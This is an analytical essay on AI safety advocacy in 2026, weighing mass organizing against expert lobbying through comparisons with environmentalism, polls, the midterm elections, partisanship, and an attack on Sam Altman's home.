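Organizers reply that the field has already tried relying on experts. Transformer's 2026 essay argues that a handful of well-connected people set out to regulate the industry behind closed doors and that this approach isn't working. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence, and that AI safety needs allies who can lend it their power. He says Congress will do something about AI in any case, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape what it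 does. He regards Leicht's position as a kind of "anti-politics".

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US has a partial answer to the fear of a takeover. His group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. He thinks a pause is already popular, so he sees his job as turning that support into action. Like the skeptics, he worries that AI could divide the parties as climate change has.

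John Sherman, who heads the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants advocates to approach the subject by what he calls "side roads". They would start with worries such as a father's unease about AI at his office, the hours his teenager spends with a chatbot, or the data center a company is building behind the school. Transformer adds that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, so the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

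That argument is weaker than it looks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic risk, and both passed even though the public ranked that risk so low. Specialists had evidently put it on the agenda without a mass movement, so a coalition could displace it.

Time is another problem. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from Britain's campaign against slavery, which combined popular support with lobbying in Parliament. It took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery in most of the empire. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long, though they could save time by enlisting members of existing organizations.

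### Who stopped the ban on state AI laws?

Both sides can cite the Senate vote of July 1, 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leicht gives much of the credit to genuine popular opposition on the right, which reached senators through Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large audience, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He adds that PauseAI's part was tiny next to Bannon's, so supporters of the ban could not dismiss the opposition as the work of AI safety donors.

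Leicht's account is plausible, but the public had won over fewer senators than the margin suggests. Two days before the vote, Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate. It would have limited the ban to five years and exempted state laws protecting children online and musicians' voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day. By then the ban was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

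The abandoned deal is the best evidence for Leicht's fear about coalition partners. Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry and had long campaigned for child safety. She nearly accepted protections for the industry and for children in return for freezing other state AI laws, presumably including any on catastrophic risk.

But the vote also supports McCoy. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had objected to the ban, mostly to defend their states' powers. They, the musicians and the child-safety groups had far more influence with Republican senators than AI safety organizations did. They also had the easier task of keeping the law as it was. Most of the lobbying fights that Baumgartner and his colleagues studied ended with the law unchanged.

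The opposition wasn't wholly spontaneous, either. Many people objected after a broadcaster told them about the ban, but this does not seem to have bothered senators. They may care less about whether someone organized the callers than about whether the organizer has his own following.

According to Trahan, after the ban's first defeat the White House tried to put it into a defense bill, and when that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to target states with AI laws. An outburst of anger can defeat a bill once, but somebody has to keep opponents ready for later attempts.

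### Protests, coalitions and demands

AI safety protests have been small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The protesters, mostly white men, asked for conditional promises, such as a commitment from company heads to pause if everyone else did. McCoy thinks talk of extinction will not bring out hundreds of people, and expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

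One small protest can't prove him right, and it took place before the Hugging Face break-in, after which PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply. But organizers had noticed the problem earlier. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, who organized the March protest, had already tried a tactic that needed fewer people. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest.

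Broader coalitions have so far kept catastrophic risk among their demands. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute helped bring about, attracted signers as far apart as Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It called for protecting children, holding companies liable, and banning superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. This counts somewhat against Leicht's view, but signing a declaration requires little sacrifice. The partners would reveal their priorities if Congress offered them only half of what they asked for, as Cruz did with Blackburn.

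Some groups have threatened candidates directly. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 7 that Guardrails Action had sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported the same day that a super PAC was targeting Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Such a warning works only if politicians believe the sender can move votes. Four weeks before an election, a group has time to buy advertisements but hardly enough to organize a district.

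Transformer argues that AI companies are most vulnerable to their customers, workers, investors and voters. Employees have tried to use their position with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They don't need large numbers, because a company can ignore protesters more easily than researchers it would struggle to replace.

### Wide support, low priority

Polls show wide support for caution. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties had already begun to differ, as de Simone feared. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought development was too fast.

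Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. But they disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. A lobbyist can show a legislator that voters want AI handled carefully, but not that they want any particular bill. This is close to Leicht's point that vague support lets politicians pass vague or ineffective laws.

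Support is also a poor measure of salience, meaning how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a *New York Times*/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent chose AI or data centers. This is compatible with the exit poll in which 56 percent called them a crucial or major factor, because voters can call many issues major but name only one as the most important. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran.

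Congress passed the acid rain law even though few Americans ranked the environment as a top problem, so an issue doesn't have to be a top public concern to produce legislation. But when it isn't, a bill is harder to pass if a well-funded industry objects.

Polls may also miss what people would say to someone who asked in person. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate in rural Virginia recalls planning to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters raised it at every event in the first week. Most asked about children, scams and jobs. But a 73-year-old watermelon grower, complaining about the price of diesel, said of "rogue bots" that "they might just kill us all." These are one politician's stories, but they suggest that the same voter can have both ordinary and catastrophic worries, as Sherman expects.

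### The November elections

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters passed 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of those 40 were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, has its own reasons to play the results down, but it is right that 40 wins in a few places are not a national vote.

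The votes were also not mainly about AI safety. The Talking Points Memo article reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

The measures could still slow AI down. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity. Some of that construction may move abroad, where the same companies would train the same models.

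AI's effect on the races for Congress is much harder to find. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from AI skeptics to AI boosters and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. Republicans in Congress as a whole averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centers, which is on the booster side.

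The evidence in Talking Points Memo is somewhat better. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But someone angry about rising bills may blame both data centers and the party in power. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) adds that most Republican voters didn't want a data center nearby either, but still voted Republican.

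Industry money had a mixed record. Bores lost his primary after Leading the Future and its affiliates spent more than $8 million against him, according to The New Republic. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in the general election, Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. The money may have had more effect before anyone voted. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* cites a September report that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid the subject of AI regulation, for fear of super PAC spending. If so, organized voters could be useful even in a district they can't swing, by giving a nervous candidate some reason to speak up.

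AI safety groups can't claim much credit for the result either. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers, won all six races where it spent money, but a committee can choose races it expects to win. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear, even though they would presumably like it to have mattered.

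Hashim concludes that AI mostly did not decide people's votes, though the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. That would fit Petrow's finding that liberal movements do better when there are more Democrats in Congress. The result also gives an early indication of whether jobs and data centers will displace catastrophic risk as a concern. Trahan wants Congress to deal with all three and puts catastrophic risk first. But she had introduced a bill on it before the election, and members who won by attacking data centers may have other priorities.

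### The risk of violence

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old, and police released them while the investigation continued.

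PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, who was said to be a senior member of another protest group, Stop AI. Stop AI also condemned violence.

Some people conclude from the April attack that telling the public AI will soon kill everyone invites violence from frightened people, so a larger audience means more danger. Transformer's essay instead suggests that the attack was foreseeable because AI safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. It points out that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives.

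The climate comparison is only partly reassuring. Responsibility for climate change is spread over thousands of companies and many decades, while warnings about AI often name a few executives and a deadline a few years away. There is also little evidence that a movement would have stopped the attacker, who had already found one of its chat servers. But keeping quiet would not remove the anger, since many of the people who cheered the attack online seem to have had no connection with AI safety and simply disliked billionaires.

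Organizers can at least control what their own people say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the remarks. An organization can dismiss an employee for such remarks and ban a stranger from its chat server, but neither step gives it control over someone who acts alone.

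## Where does the comparison break down?

Unlike the Sierra Club, most AI safety organizations had staff before they had members. AI safety and environmentalism also differ in how much time they have, how visible the harm is, how many companies they need to influence, and who has the technical knowledge.

### A shorter timetable

An organization that expects the decisive years to come soon has less reason to build chapters. Suppose an organizer costs $100,000 a year and her chapter takes two years to become useful. If the important votes come within three years, the group pays $300,000 for one useful year. Over ten years it pays $1 million for eight useful years, or $125,000 each. A lobbyist who already knows the committee staff is useful almost at once.

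Environmental groups had more time than AI safety organizations may have. EDF was 23 years old when Congress passed the acid rain law it had helped design, but many AI safety advocates think the decisive period will end within a few years.

The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* nonetheless advised AI safety groups to play a long game, because it expected the most serious risks to come later. It pointed out that many well-drafted parts of the 2022 climate law came from organizations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know legislators. Access also takes time to build, so a short timetable favors groups that already have it.

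Volunteers can sometimes organize quickly, as the local groups fighting toxic waste did in the mid-1980s. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Shapira that his biggest problem was finding the capacity to use everyone who offered to help. Shapira doubted that such coalition-building would lead to action quickly enough.

On balance, a short timetable favors seeking access and allying with people who are already organized. But nobody knows the timetable, and if the decisive years turn out to be the late 2030s, advocates who skipped the chapters will have wasted a decade they could have spent building them.

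### Harm people can see

Early environmentalists campaigned against smog in Los Angeles and plans to dam the Grand Canyon, whereas catastrophic harm from AI is still mostly a prediction. This favors specialists over volunteers, because a legislator's aide may read a risk assessment, but few people will volunteer to prevent a harm that has not yet happened.

The events of 2026 changed this somewhat. By mid-October the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 260 incidents that year in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The database covers many kinds of harm, so this is not a count of near-catastrophes. But incidents like the Hugging Face break-in give organizers examples to cite.

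Data centers give people something to fight near home, as waste dumps did in the 1980s. But residents who stopped an incinerator also stopped its smoke, while an AI company can often satisfy a data center's neighbors without making its AI any safer. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, describes a bill that would make the largest data centers pay for their costs to the electricity grid. Other proposals would require reports on water use and air quality. A company could comply with all of these measures and still train the same models.

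A ban on new data centers would do more, but perhaps not enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* notes that engineers can make models more capable through better algorithms, without more computing power. Data centers make it easier to mobilize people, but someone still has to turn their anger into rules for AI models.

### A few companies

AI safety organizations have far fewer companies to follow than environmental groups did. The environmental laws of the 1970s covered thousands of factories and sewage plants. In October 2026, when Democratic leaders of House committees asked about AI companies' security practices and about systems that had done things their designers did not intend, they wrote to five companies, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. A small staff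 can get to know so few companies, which favors access, but protesters can also easily tell which offices to target.

The closest environmental parallel may be the damage to the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it, and a few companies, led by Du Pont, made most of them. The Reagan administration supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these chemicals, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988, as AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* recounts. Scientists and negotiators did most of the work of securing the treaty, although many Americans had already stopped buying aerosol sprays in the 1970s.

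Du Pont could hope to sell replacements for the chemicals it gave up, but according to the 2023 essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe AI. If that is right, specialists will find it harder to negotiate a similar bargain with AI companies.

Some of these companies' founders were also worried about AI's dangers before they started building it. In the fossil fuel industry, few people would admit for a long time that climate change was a problem. Shared worries make it easier for AI safety organizations to get access to the companies, but they may also make it harder to criticize them, much as the Sierra Club's leaders once held back from criticizing their friends in the Forest Service.

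A sympathetic company also has rivals, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because a competitor might not pause. A law could bind all five companies, but to pass it advocates would need votes in Congress, which a friendly chief executive can't provide.

### Knowledge inside the companies

The scientists who founded EDF could study DDT's effects on ospreys without a chemical company's permission, but outsiders can't test an AI model that a company keeps private or see how much of its research the company has handed over to AI. Of the four differences, this one gives AI safety organizations the strongest reason to seek access.

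People inside AI companies can't always speak for themselves. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published interviews about existential risk with current and former employees. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that such interviews usually come from former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak. He reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and O'Callahan thought AI was already advancing too fast.

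Public pressure can also get information out of companies. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released, and local groups used the figures in their campaigns. AI companies may face similar pressure to disclose. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have asked the five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request, but from January the Democrats' committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

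Alarm has also created demand for outside experts. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington that autumn to see one representative, about six came in with questions. Soares gained this access without organizing any of their constituents, because the public and the press had started to pay attention.

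### How environmentalism became partisan

The four differences affect how AI safety organizations can gain influence, and partisanship affects what they can achieve with it. Even a group with excellent access to one party can't get a bill passed if the other party can block it.

Jeffrey Heninger studied this problem in a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Protecting the environment had been popular in both parties, and as late as 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations treaty on climate change without a roll-call vote. A decade later, climate change divided the parties sharply, though it didn't in France or South Korea, whose politics are also very partisan. Heninger concluded that the split was not inevitable, and that particular people had caused it by their choice of allies.

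By one account, Al Gore, then a young congressman, led hearings in the early 1980s against the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. When environmentalists took up climate change later in the decade, they allied with Gore and other Democrats and did not seriously look for a comparable Republican ally. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and contributions to politicians, and found allies in conservative think tanks.

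Two defeats then widened the gap. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear power, which also emits no carbon dioxide. Industries lobbied for more exemptions until the administration dropped the tax. The following year Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years, partly by opposing the tax. In 1997 the administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for developing countries, although the Senate had unanimously opposed any such treaty. Surveys before and after the Kyoto debate found little change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

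In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger mainly recommends finding allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts. He also tells activists to keep trying after a partisan split begins, to avoid proposing badly designed bills that will lose, and not to adopt their allies' positions on unrelated issues. He favors local issues because local politics is less partisan. He applies this advice to AI safety, which in 2024 reminded him of climate change in the 1980s, but warns that learning too much from a single case is risky.

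### Could environmentalists have prevented it?

The mock peer review *a review of why did environmentalism become partisan* recommends rejecting Heninger's report. It objects that he says little about what environmental groups did in those years, unless Gore and Clinton count as part of the movement. He also doesn't explain what the groups should have done differently, or where they would have found a Republican counterpart to Gore. The reviewer suggests that the partisan split was inevitable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and each side was powerful enough to win over a party. On this view, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

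Heninger calls the companies' choices "more blameworthy" than the environmentalists', but says he focuses on the environmentalists because activists can control only their own actions.

The history of the national groups partly supports both sides. The Sierra Club endorsed Walter Mondale against Reagan in 1984, so at least one large group had chosen a party before climate change became a major issue. But *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the summary of Heninger's argument, overstates the case in saying that environmentalists did not pursue alliances with Republicans. EDF worked with George H.W. Bush's White House and helped pass the acid rain law, though this did not stop the parties from dividing over climate change a few years later.

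The timing of the opposition doesn't settle the dispute either. A conservative think tank published its first skeptical work on climate change in 1991, before Clinton and Gore took office, which suggests that their mistakes didn't start the opposition. But such publications became common only in 1996 and 1997, after the energy tax had failed. Heninger is unsure whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. Theda Skocpol stressed Republican opposition when she explained why Congress did not pass the 2009–10 bill to cap carbon emissions. Organized opposition would probably have appeared whatever environmentalists did, though a better-designed tax and more Republican allies might have made it slower to capture a party.

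If the reviewer is right, AI safety groups can't avoid a similar fight just by being friendly to Republicans. AI companies have much more to lose from strict limits than from the disclosure rules they have accepted. But the industry has not united behind one party so far. The super PAC network Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Gage counts $27.9 million in midterm spending by Leading the Future's side, well below the total for groups favoring safeguards, which got some of their money from Anthropic. In the 1990s, no oil company paid for campaigns on the environmentalists' side on anything like that scale.

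### The parties on AI in late 2026

Republican voters used to worry more about AI than Democratic voters did. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats. Among all adults, the share was 52 percent in both years. Liberal Democrats had become much more worried and conservative Republicans much less so, while moderates in both parties had hardly changed. Opinion shifted similarly during the Kyoto debate.

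The size of the gap depends on the question. In the table, the May figures come from Fox News (2026), the June figures from Pew, and the July figures from the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland survey. The national October figures come from the AP-NORC poll, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and the Georgia figures from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The November figures come from an NBC News exit poll, quoted in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

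| 2026 | Percentage who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83 | 77 |
| June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56 | 49 |
| July | There should be a federal agency for AI | 85 | 79 |
| October | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 |
| October (Georgia) | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82 | 61 |
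| October (Georgia) | Opposed to more data centers | 79 | 47 |
| November | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 65 | 39 |

The gaps are wider in the autumn polls, but the questions changed too, so this may not be a trend. Republicans still mostly favor regulation. They differ from Democrats more over data centers, although Heninger expected local issues like these to cut across party lines. This may be partly because Democrats made data centers a national campaign issue. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on reporting by Politico, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign.

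Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so neither yet owns the issue the way Democrats came to own climate change. The parties' leaders are further apart than their voters. President Trump has called the dangers of AI a "hoax", while Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. But Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously. Steinhauser names Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as Republicans leading on the issue.

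AI safety campaigners may still be choosing the same allies as environmentalists did. According to ynet, Democrats won four Republican districts that the campaigners had targeted. This was a success for the campaigners, but it gave Republicans in Congress a reason to treat them as opponents.

They will need some of those Republicans. Even with every Democrat's vote, a bill needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Supporters could instead attach AI rules to a budget or defense bill that has to pass, but Trump could still threaten to veto that bill.

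An international agreement would be harder still, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But in the Maryland survey, large majorities of both parties favored treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs. Republicans may like a particular treaty better than coordination in general, but Kyoto suggests that their support could shrink once a Democratic president signs one.
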